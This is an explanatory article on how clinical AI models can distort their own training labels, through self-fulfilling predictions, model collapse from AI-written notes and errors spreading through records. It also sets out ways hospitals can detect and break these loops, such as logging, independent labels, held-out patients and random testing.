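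In the paper's main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 60% to 70% for slow-growing tumours and from 20% to 50% for fast-growing ones.

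| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 70 | 70 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 50 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 60% | 75% |

Thirty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC improves because the two groups now differ more. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found increases of more than 10 percentage points in numerical experiments that did not assume extreme treatment effects.

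A falling AUC can be a good sign for the same reason. If a model identifies high-risk patients and treatment then lowers their risk, they become more like the other patients and harder to tell apart from them. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC fell would be giving up a model that worked.

Calibration is more revealing in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours but only 20% of the patients survive. But helpful models lose their calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors use it to choose treatments, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. Retraining would hide the problem, because the new version would correctly predict 20% survival and its calibration would look excellent.

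The proofs cover a simple case with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. The calibration result also doesn't apply to diagnosis, because naming a disease correctly doesn't change whether the patient had it. A diagnostic model can therefore stay calibrated against the true disease and still be very useful.

Self-fulfilling predictions can occur without software, and their errors can pass from an old method to a new one. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If a test indicates severe brain damage, doctors may withdraw life support, and the patient dies whether or not the test was right. One established test, which measures the brain's response to nerve stimulation, has an estimated false positive rate of 7.7%.

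Researchers who develop a new test, perhaps one that uses machine learning, compare its predictions with what happened to patients who were given the old test. Some of those patients died because the old test was wrong. A new test that makes the same mistake will appear correct, and one that avoids it will appear to have missed a death. Mertens and colleagues point out that this happens even if doctors never see the new test's results.

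The same could happen with diagnoses. If one model has led doctors to record meningitis as malaria, another developer's model trained on those records will inherit the errors, even if nobody retrains the first model.

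## What happens when AI-written notes and reports become training data

Generative AI writes consultation notes, X-ray reports and discharge summaries, and developers may later train new models on that text. Doing this repeatedly can cause model collapse, in which rare content disappears from successive models' output until little remains except the most common phrases and findings.

### How rare findings disappear

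Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 X-ray reports, one of which mentions a rib fracture, and the model learns the 1% rate exactly. The model then writes 100 new reports, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them mentions a fracture is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no examples of fractures to learn from, and neither does any later model, because each one trains only on its predecessor's reports.

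Even if the first batch includes a fracture, the second may not. The chance that fractures have disappeared is 53% after two batches, 62% after three and 68% after four. In some runs their share rises to 2% or 3%, which keeps the average over many runs at 1%. But even a share that has risen can later fall to zero, and after that fractures never return.

If 100 of 10,000 reports mention a fracture, the chance of losing every mention in one batch is practically zero. Random sampling is therefore likely to erase a condition mainly when the data set is small or the condition is very rare.

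The way a model chooses its words can do much more damage. Developers often stop language models from using unlikely words because those words can produce nonsense. With nucleus sampling and a cut-off of 95%, the model chooses only from the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If "intact" has a probability of 99% at some point in a report and "fractured" has 1%, the model always writes "intact", and fractures disappear from the reports after one batch of any size. Another setting, temperature, can exaggerate the differences between probabilities. Without nucleus sampling, a temperature of 0.7 would reduce the 1% to 0.14% in the first batch and to less than 0.01% in the second. Both settings make a model that samples behave more like one that reports only the top-ranked diagnosis.

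The term "model collapse" became widely known in 2024, when Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described the effect in *Nature*. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguished early collapse, when rare content is lost, from late collapse, when a model's output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two causes besides finite samples: a model may be unable to represent the data fully, and training may not find the best version of the model.

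Researchers define model collapse differently, which makes their warnings hard to compare. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it makes significantly larger errors than one trained on the same amount of natural data. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic (AI-generated) data can stop a model from improving. It also cites the objection that many catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training. Both can be true, since a model that has stopped improving may still perform well.

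### Five generations of medical text

He et al. tested for collapse in medicine by training series of five models, numbered generation 0 to generation 4. They trained generation 0 on real documents and then used it to generate synthetic ones. They trained each later generation only on the previous generation's output.

Each generation started from the original general-purpose model instead of its predecessor, so any decline had to come from the training text and not from damage accumulated in one model. But the reset also erased what generation 0 had learned directly from real documents, so medical details could reach later generations only through synthetic text.

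The largest experiment used 216,307 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model wrote reports without seeing an image or any information about a patient. By generation 4, its vocabulary had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200, and 95% of its reports followed a narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures were absent from the reports the researchers sampled. The remaining conditions were mainly pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion (fluid around the lungs).

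With so many reports, bad luck in sampling can't explain the loss of findings like these. The researchers generated the text with a 95% cut-off and a temperature of 0.7, as in the fracture example, and those settings probably account for much of the loss.

A second experiment used 790 clinical notes from several specialties. The researchers measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 17 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words.

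| Generation | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 656 | 17 |
| 1 | 464 | 81 |
| 2 | 379 | 214 |
| 3 | 303 | 440 |
| 4 | 222 | 787 |

A newer and larger model, Qwen3-8B, deteriorated in a different way. After He and colleagues trained it on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients in Beijing, its vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456. Many of the new words had nothing to do with medicine, while terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A developer who monitored only the variety of words would have concluded that the model was improving.

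Giving the model information about the patient didn't prevent the decline either. In another experiment, a larger version of GPT-2 received each patient's diagnoses and medications and wrote instructions for the patient to follow after leaving hospital. Useful content, such as when to take a medicine or return for a check-up, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 instances per 1,000 words.

### X-ray reports that reassure everyone

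The experiment closest to diagnosis used R2GenGPT, which combines an image model with the language model Llama 2 to write reports on X-rays. Each generation of the model trained on the same 9,781 real chest X-rays, but from generation 1 onward, it trained on reports generated by the previous generation.

The average detection rate for five serious findings, including effusion and collapsed lung (pneumothorax), fell from 80% in generation 0 to 8% in generation 4. The rate of false reassurance (reports of "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality) rose from 13.3% to 40.3%, and the share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. The rate of invented findings stayed at around 20%, so the models got worse mainly by leaving out real findings.

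This model generated reports with beam search, which looks for the most probable report as a whole, rather than by sampling words. If an abnormality is faint and most similar X-rays are clear, the most probable report is a normal one. The next generation of the model then learns from an abnormal image paired with a normal report, so mislabelling makes "normal" over-represented.

Several of the paper's figures for this experiment conflict, even in its fourth version. In one passage, detection of pneumothorax falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of X-rays reported as showing pneumothorax rises from 34.2% to 95.2%, although the paper also describes 95.2% of the reports as normal. The rise may come from counting phrases such as "no pneumothorax", which a standard normal report would contain.

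The paper also gives two figures for the share of normal reports at the start, 60% and 40.1%. These add up to about 100%, so one passage may have swapped normal and abnormal. It also gives two figures for the drop in an overall safety score, 55% and 70%. The score falls from 0.843 to 0.381, which is a 55% drop. A 70% drop would leave 0.25, but the stable rate of invented findings alone contributes about 0.27, so the 70% figure must be wrong.

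The false reassurance figures are the same throughout the paper, but their meaning isn't entirely clear. If generation 4 labelled 95% of X-rays normal and detected only 8% of serious findings, far more than 40% of patients with such findings should have received a normal report. The 40.3% may be a share of all reports, or may count only those with an explicit reassuring phrase. Either way, the models clearly became much worse at reporting disease, but the exact numbers need checking before anyone relies on them.

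### Synthetic images and physicians' corrections

He and colleagues also trained image generators, starting with 5,534 real chest X-rays. By generation 4, pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) had become less common in the synthetic images, while enlarged hearts remained about as common. The share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%.

The researchers trained one classifier on 5,000 synthetic X-rays and another on 5,000 real ones to see how useful synthetic images were for diagnosis. On real test images, the classifier trained on synthetic X-rays had an AUC 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones gave no consistent benefit.

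Some of this harm may be avoidable. In *Rethinking Bias in Generative Data Augmentation for Medical AI*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrected the fine detail in synthetic brain scans, chest X-rays and eye images. Classifiers trained with the corrected images did significantly better than those trained with uncorrected ones.

Finally, He and colleagues asked two physicians to edit 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. The summaries covered 25 patients, with one version of each patient's summary from each of four generations, and the physicians didn't know which generation had written each one. In this test, generation 1 had trained on real summaries.

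| Generation | Text the physicians changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% |
| 2 | 65.4% |
| 3 and 4, on average | 87.6% |

Even the model trained on real summaries needed more than half of its text changed, so its output was poor from the start. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study of an AI scribe (software that drafts a note from a recorded consultation), found that physicians typically changed 9.0% of the words. The two studies measured editing differently, but that difference can't explain the whole gap.

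### Mixing, volume and filtering

He et al. tried three remedies on GPT-2, using 5,000 X-ray reports per generation. They replaced some synthetic reports with real ones, generated more synthetic reports, or filtered the reports before training. The table shows perplexity on real reports after four generations, compared with about 5.4 at the start.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
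|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

Adding real reports helped greatly, but adding more synthetic ones didn't, because the models that wrote them had already lost the rare content. He et al. recommend using at least 50–75% real data, but by this measure most of the benefit came from the first 25%.

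The vocabulary results were less encouraging. With 25% real reports, the models' output contained 43 different words by generation 4, fewer than the 62 with no real reports. The paper gives two starting values for vocabulary in this experiment, 6,025 words and 3,611. A model with a perplexity of 8.2 can still predict real reports fairly well, so it must retain much of what they contain. The 43-word vocabulary of its output therefore again suggests that the generation settings were suppressing rare content.

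The filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports, which are more likely to describe rare conditions. With 25% real data, it raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93. For images, 25% real data with filtering produced nearly the same quality as 50% real data without filtering. A developer can use the filter only if someone knows which reports are real.

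Even when real data is mixed in, retraining can also cause a loss that category counts don't show. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image generators six times on mixtures of real and synthetic pictures of clothing, with random noise added to some of the synthetic data. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The medical equivalent would be a data set that still contains many reports labelled "pneumonia", but fewer and fewer that describe a typical case.

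Developers may not need to add new real data each time they train a model if they keep the old data. Zhang et al. cite several studies in which models trained on a growing collection of real and synthetic data didn't collapse completely. By contrast, He et al. discarded the real documents after generation 0 in their main experiments.

### How much of the record AI writes

No national figure exists for the share of clinical text that AI has written, but studies of AI scribes give some idea. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two thirds of US hospitals with records software from Epic, a major supplier, had adopted AI scribes. But these hospitals may use scribes for only a few of their notes.

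Clinicians' use of AI scribes varies widely. A study of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres found that 21% had adopted one, according to HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026). Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026) reports that 70% of physicians in the University of California, San Francisco health system used one in 2026.

*Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that 20.1% of visit notes at Vanderbilt involved an AI scribe by the end of March 2025, ten weeks after more than 2,400 clinicians gained access to one. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that AI drafted 26,583 of 315,242 notes (about 8%) in a network of emergency departments between May 2024 and June 2025, although half of the clinicians had used the scribe. Both counts are more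 than a year old, and the share has probably risen since.

If a fifth of notes begin as AI drafts of ordinary length, and physicians change 9% of the words in those drafts, about 18% of the text in all notes is AI-written. The share would be higher if the drafts were longer than other notes, as they were in a study summarised by Wong (2026) in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*.

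The share of AI-written text in a dataset is hard to measure by reading the notes. In *The detectability paradox*, clinicians could tell AI-written medical reports from human ones with only 60% accuracy, while an automated classifier achieved 98%.

AI-written text also doesn't always contain an AI's diagnosis. An AI scribe summarises a real conversation, and the diagnosis in the note normally comes from the doctor. In He and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-2 instead wrote reports about invented patients. Their X-ray experiment is a better comparison for software that drafts diagnostic reports, but the scribe figures don't measure how common such software is.

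### What real notes and human review change

The main limitation of He and colleagues' study is that, outside the tests of mixing and filtering, every generation after the first trained on synthetic data alone. Hospital records also contain notes that people wrote, and clinicians are supposed to check AI drafts before signing them. The physicians in the study corrected the discharge summaries extensively, but the researchers didn't train the next generation on the corrected versions, which are the ones a hospital would have in its records.

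A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each model in the X-ray experiment reports 60% as many serious findings as its training reports do. Five models in a row would reduce the share of findings reported to 0.6⁵, or 8%, which matches generation 4. Now suppose that AI drafts only some of the reports, that reviewers add a share of the findings it left out, and that radiologists working alone record every finding:

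findings recorded = (1 − AI share) + AI share × [d + share of omissions caught × (1 − d)]

Here d is the share of findings in the AI's drafts, which is 0.6 times the share recorded in the previous round. Each new model trains only on the latest round.

| Reports drafted by AI | Omissions reviewers catch | Findings recorded after one round | After five rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 60% | 8% | 0% |
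| 100% | Half | 80% | 71% | 71% |
| 20% | None | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| 20% | Half | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The findings disappear completely only if AI drafts everything and nobody corrects it. In the other cases, the loss levels off quickly because reviewers and radiologists keep adding information from real patients. The results from He and colleagues are therefore good evidence of how collapse could happen in medical text, but they don't reliably predict how far it would go in a hospital.

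We know much less about how well clinicians review the drafts than this table suggests. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that checking the drafts reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in one set of speech-recognition notes. But it warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. Omissions were also the main failure in the X-ray experiment.

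Clinicians leave some drafts unchanged. In the pilot study of the AI scribe, physicians did not edit 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data. Sanmark (2026) excluded 138,196 scribe notes with no recorded editing time from an analysis, but some clinicians may have edited them in another program or discarded them. More reassuringly, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edit most heavily in the assessment and plan, the section that normally contains the diagnosis.

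He and colleagues argue that hurried clinicians will approve fluent but unsafe text. That is plausible, but the physicians in their test rewrote most of the worst summaries. Those physicians had been asked to edit, so the test doesn't show what they would do at the end of a long shift.

The loss would also be uneven. Reviewers would probably restore a large effusion that the AI left out but miss a subtle pneumothorax, so the average could stay high while the hardest cases disappeared from the training data.

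### Errors that spread without retraining

AI-written text can affect later AI output as soon as it enters a patient's record, because other models use the record to write new documents. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this by altering records from 300 hospital admissions and asking language models to summarise each patient's stay.

In one experiment, researchers inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into medical records. When these summaries made up half of a record, another language model rated the final summary's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the researchers inserted the same amount of text copied from human notes. The effect was modest, about half of the normal variation between two attempts at the same summary. The content of the AI summaries seems to have caused it, because human notes that an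 AI had merely reworded did no measurable harm.

In the other experiment, the researchers added a diagnosis that the record didn't support, worded as an unconfirmed possibility. The main model repeated this diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it rarely does, though the difference could be due to chance. Standard measures of summary quality didn't detect the change.

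A clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases judged only 14 of the added diagnoses truly unsupported. The model had repeated 7 of those 14, and the clinician thought 5 of the 7 were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

The summaries almost always described the diagnosis as possible. But if a doctor signed one without noticing the addition, the US coding rule for suspected conditions could turn an unsupported possibility into a confirmed diagnosis, and later into a training label. Liu and colleagues didn't follow the summaries through coding or training. This error adds diagnoses to the record, whereas the X-ray models mostly omitted them, so AI-written text could make some conditions over-represented while others disappear.

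## How the loop can be detected and broken

The loop closes only if developers retrain a model on records it has influenced. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, but such retraining seems to be rare among authorised diagnostic devices. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes marketed devices as generally locked, meaning that the manufacturer can't change the model without controlled testing and a regulatory assessment.

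Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found such plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The makers of the other 140 can still submit a changed version for review, so this figure doesn't show how many devices will change.

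An update doesn't always involve new records. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. Its maker used a pre-approved plan to develop a second version that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) report in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* that the developers trained the new part on the same group of patients as the first version. The second version therefore didn't learn from diagnoses that doctors made with the first version's help.

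Prediction models that hospitals build themselves are more likely to complete the loop than models they buy. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reported that health care still relied mainly on fixed models that need periodic updating. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, for example, planned to retrain its model of suicide risk on more recent data. Hospitals often can't retrain models they buy, because the licence may forbid it.

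### A sepsis model fitted to each hospital

The most widely used exception is a sepsis model from Epic, the records supplier. Epic released the first version in 2018 and the second, which hospitals can train on their own patients, in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. More than 100 organisations still used the first. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, the second versions of several other Epic models are expected to allow local training too.

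Wong and colleagues studied four health systems that had all used the first version to alert clinicians before switching to the second. Each system fitted the second version to its own past records. The paper doesn't give the dates of those records, but if any come from the years when the first version was sending alerts, the second version learned partly from the effects of the first.

The study's definition of sepsis makes this plausible. A patient counted as having sepsis if organ function worsened around the time of a suspected infection, and an infection counted as suspected only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompts a culture and antibiotics can therefore help create a positive label, while an untreated patient with sepsis counts as not having it.

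This is the closest thing to the full loop in widespread use, but nobody has measured how many labels the first version changed. Each site also fitted the model only once, so the study can't show whether errors grow over several rounds.

### Keeping a log of the model's influence

Before retraining a model, a hospital needs to know which diagnoses the model influenced. For each patient, the hospital can store the model's version and output, whether the clinician saw the output, and which tests and diagnosis followed. Davis and colleagues could check two models at Vanderbilt because its systems had already stored every prediction.

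The most useful addition to the log would be the clinician's own diagnosis, entered before seeing the model's. In the earlier retraining example, 30 of the clinic's 100 patients have condition B. The model reports condition A for 90 patients, so all 90 diagnoses would count as possibly influenced if the log held only the model's outputs. If clinicians had also entered their first impressions, the log would show the four patients in whom they recognised B and then accepted A.

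Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice takes clinicians time at every consultation, but it may also make them less likely to follow bad advice. In Kunar's experiments, people missed fewer cancers when they searched an image before seeing the computer's marks.

Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because this helps explain apparent changes in its accuracy. A developer could also use this log to leave suspect records out of retraining. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, excluding records worked well for predicted deaths, but in the clinic it could remove nearly everyone from the retraining data. The log also can't show what was wrong with a patient. As Adebamowo and colleagues point out, intact documentation can't make up for a badly chosen target, and a label may record a lack of testing instead of a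 lack of disease.

### Labels the model could not have influenced

A biopsy or culture can settle what a patient had, regardless of the model's output. The comparison of the two versions of Fibresolve used 300 patients from registries and clinical trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. The FDA authorised the software in 2024, so it can't have affected their diagnoses. Surgical tissue samples were available for 94.7% of the patients, and specialists also considered how the disease had developed over time.

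The second version found 44.6% of the patients with pulmonary fibrosis, compared with 41.0% for the first, and its specificity was 88.0%, compared with 86.6%. These differences could be due to chance, but the plan only required the new version to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and not be much worse than the first. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of cases. The listed affiliations include IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

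Few hospitals could collect labels like these routinely. A surgical lung biopsy can cause serious complications or death, so doctors reserve it for patients they can't diagnose any other way. A data set based on biopsies will over-sample these patients. Cultures are much safer, but their results also exist only for patients whose doctors ordered them.

A second AI model's agreement with a diagnosis is weaker confirmation than a tissue sample, though it would be cheaper to get. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges from different model families share errors, so two models may agree on a wrong diagnosis.

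Once a hospital has a reliable set of labels, it can test every retrained model on them before use. Afdideh and colleagues showed this with a sepsis model and a fixed test set of 4,067 patients. The first model found 72.3% of the cases. After the researchers mixed records from another hospital into the training data, the retrained model found 70.2%. The drop exceeded the 1.5 points they allowed, so their system sent the model for clinical review. When they added a large batch of corrupted records, the model found only 42.8% of the cases and the system rejected it.

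The system also had a drift score, which compares new patients' findings with those of earlier patients. The score was zero in the round that led to clinical review. A feedback loop could also leave the score at zero, because it can change the labels while the patients stay the same. A hospital that monitored only changes in its patients would miss the loop.

The fixed test can miss a worse model. In the demonstration, the next model passed with an even lower sensitivity of 69.7%. A test set also goes out of date. In one of Adam and colleagues' simulations, a model raised fewer false alarms on its original data while it was getting worse on new patients. A hospital would therefore need to keep adding recent patients with independent labels to the test set.

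### Patients whose care the model does not inform

The most direct way to measure a model's effect on the records is to withhold it from the care of some patients. Balcarcel and colleagues describe trials that randomly assign whole units, hospitals or teams to work with or without a model. If those without it record more cases of a condition, and independent tests confirm those cases, the model is causing clinicians to miss the condition.

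The held-out patients' records can also serve as training data. They contain the clinicians' mistakes but none of the model's, so in the clinic example they would list 18 of the 30 B cases instead of 14. Taori and Hashimoto's formula limits the drift from what people would have recorded to twice the model's own error if these clinicians supply half of the new labels, and to ten times that error if they supply a tenth.

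How large must the group be? Davis and colleagues refer hospitals to methods by Riley and colleagues for calculating how many patients they need to check a model's accuracy. Measuring its effect on the records is a different problem, but a standard formula for comparing two percentages gives a rough answer:

patients per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of patients recorded as having the condition without the model, and p₂ is the share with it. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

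| Condition | Recorded without the model | Recorded with the model | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in the clinic example | 18% | 14% | 1,300 |
| Meningitis in the malaria example | 6% | 5.5% | 34,000 |
| A condition a tenth as common | 0.6% | 0.55% | 360,000 |

A single hospital could detect the first effect but probably not the third. Holding out fewer patients would take longer. If the clinic held out one patient in ten, it would need about 790 patients without the model and 7,100 with it, three times as many in total. Randomising whole wards also requires more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to get similar diagnoses.

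The ethical objection is that a helpful model would be withheld from people who could benefit. In the malaria example, a held-out group of 34,000 would include 3,400 patients with meningitis. If the model helped doctors find 64 of every 100 cases instead of 60, 136 of these patients would go undiagnosed because it was withheld. If it lowered the number from 60 to 55, withholding it would save 170 from a missed diagnosis. Nobody knows beforehand whether the model helps or harms, and this uncertainty is the main justification for the trial.

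That argument is harder to make once a hospital depends on a model. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both sepsis models silently, with no alerts, but considered this infeasible because the hospitals relied on them for patient care. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials can be expensive and take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

Testing a model before launch avoids some of these problems. Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) then ran it for more than five months in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. This gave the hospitals 198,494 encounters that the new model hadn't influenced, without taking away a tool that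 doctors were already using. But this kind of baseline becomes less useful as patients and medical practice change.

### Testing patients nobody suspects

Clinicians working without a model also miss cases. A hospital can find these by testing a random sample of patients in whom nobody suspects the condition.

Suppose the clinic has 10,000 patients instead of 100. Of these, 9,000 look like A patients, but 2,000 of the 9,000 have B. With the model in use, clinicians record only 400 of those 2,000 cases. If the clinic tests 200 of the 9,000 at random, about 44 will have B. Each tested patient represents 45 of the 9,000, so the estimate is about 2,000 cases, with a margin of error of roughly 500. Two hundred tests are enough to show that the records omit most of the cases.

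Finding rare conditions takes more tests. If only 0.5% of the unsuspected patients had the condition, there would be a 37% chance that 200 tests found no cases. It would take about 600 tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In the policing model, a modest number of crimes reported by residents prevented most of the distortion, and random tests would play the same role. In UK Biobank, where every participant gave blood, models trained on the test results found more undiagnosed disease than models trained on recorded diagnoses. Neither study tested a random sample of hospital patients.

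Randomly testing patients for anaemia or diabetes involves an extra blood test. A random lumbar puncture on someone with an ordinary fever would be very hard to justify, because the procedure is unpleasant and can cause harm. When a diagnosis requires such a procedure, a hospital could instead contact a random sample of patients some weeks later and ask whether another doctor had changed their diagnosis. This would find fewer missed cases but would not put patients at risk.

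### Estimating what the missing tests would have shown

Statistical methods can make up for some of the missing tests. Suppose doctors strongly suspect condition B in 200 of 1,000 patients, and they test most of those 200 but few of the other 800.

| | High suspicion | Low suspicion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Have B | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Tested | 160 | 80 | 240 |
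| Positive tests | 80 | 4 | 84 |

The true rate is 14%. A developer who labels untested patients negative gets 84 out of 1,000, or 8.4%. Leaving them out gives 84 out of 240, or 35%. A better method divides the positive tests in each group by the share of that group that doctors tested:

80 ÷ 0.8 + 4 ÷ 0.1 = 100 + 40 = 140

Developers can apply the same weights during training, so that each tested patient in the low-suspicion group counts ten times. Alternatively, they can treat the untested patients' labels as unknown. They train a model on the tested patients, use it to estimate each untested patient's probability of B, retrain on those estimates, and repeat until the estimates stabilize.

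Both approaches assume that, within each group, tested and untested patients are alike. If doctors had noticed something that isn't in the records and tested the sickest of the low-suspicion patients, they might have found 8 cases instead of 4. The weighted total would then be 180, which is too high. If they had tested none of the 800, there would be nothing to weight, and the method would miss all 40 cases. Testing a small random sample of patients can reveal either problem, which the statistics alone can't do.

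Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that repair is second best, because their correction relied on blood tests and some models did better when trained directly on those tests. Correcting the base rate is simpler, but it fixes only over-sampling.

### Showing more than one diagnosis

Some remedies change what the model shows clinicians. In the clinic, the model reports A for all 90 patients who look like A patients, although 20 of them have B. If it listed both conditions with their probabilities, clinicians might rely on it less. If they used their own judgement for three quarters of these patients instead of half, recorded cases of B would rise from 14 to 16, which recovers half of the loss.

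If clinicians tested for B because it was on the list, they could find more cases than they had without the model. Testing all 90 patients would find all 20 cases if the test were perfect, which is 4.5 tests per case. For a blood test, that may be a good use of money. A long list of unlikely diseases for every patient would lead to far more tests per case, and clinicians might stop reading it.

The skew in the model's probabilities also affects the list. After one retraining, the clinic's model gives B a probability of 4%, so software that hid everything below 5% would still show only A. A developer could instead require the software to show certain dangerous conditions, such as meningitis in a patient with fever and headache, whatever their probability.

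Trials of AI diagnosis lists, such as those with RaDaR and with the Spanish family doctors, have mainly compared using a list with using no AI. To isolate the effect of the list, researchers would need to give one group of doctors the full list and another only its first entry, then compare which tests the two groups ordered.

### Monitoring each condition

A model can have high overall accuracy and still fail to find one condition, so hospitals should measure sensitivity separately for each condition. The choice of labels matters just as much. The clinic's model recognises only the ten obvious cases among the 30 patients with B, so its true sensitivity for B is 33%.

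| Recorded cases of B | Sensitivity measured against the records |
|---|---|
| 18, before the model | 56% |
| 14, after one year | 71% |
| 10, if clinicians' skill also declines | 100% |

The model is the same in every row, but its measured sensitivity rises because the cases it misses disappear from the records. Monitoring by condition therefore works only with labels from independent tests or careful follow-up.

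Small numbers also make a model's sensitivity hard to measure. A hospital might confirm only five cases of a rare condition in three months. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% would still have a 26% chance of finding three or fewer of them, for a measured sensitivity of 60% or less. Davis and colleagues suggest that small organisations could monitor models jointly by sharing data.

The numbers can also change for harmless reasons. At Vanderbilt, the suicide-risk model at first flagged about 19 patients for every one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In February 2021 this jumped to about 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group, the figure was still about 22.

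Another check is to score only the predictions a model made before clinicians acted. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already suspected an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment. The second version's AUC didn't fall when researchers counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

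### Why a steady count is not enough

Hospitals can track how often each diagnosis appears without extra tests, so they may be tempted to track nothing else. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that the new sepsis model's alerts could have changed which patients received cultures and antibiotics, making the model look more accurate than it was. But the rate of sepsis at the four health systems hadn't changed significantly, and they took this as a sign that the model hadn't affected the labels much.

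An unchanged rate of diagnosis makes a large effect in one direction less likely, but two opposite errors could cancel out. Suppose a hospital records 330 cases of sepsis among 10,000 patients every year. A new model prompts treatment for 40 patients who don't have sepsis, and its low scores lead doctors to overlook 40 who do. The count is still 330, but 80 labels have changed. The first version of the model was already sending alerts during the comparison period, so an unchanged rate could also mean that both versions influenced the records to the same extent.

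Automatic warnings based on diagnosis counts can miss a feedback loop. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example in which a hospital rechecks a model if the condition's frequency shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72. If the 10% is relative, a drop in recorded meningitis from 60 cases to 55 wouldn't trigger a recheck. The AUC might not reveal the problem either, because its labels would come from the same records.

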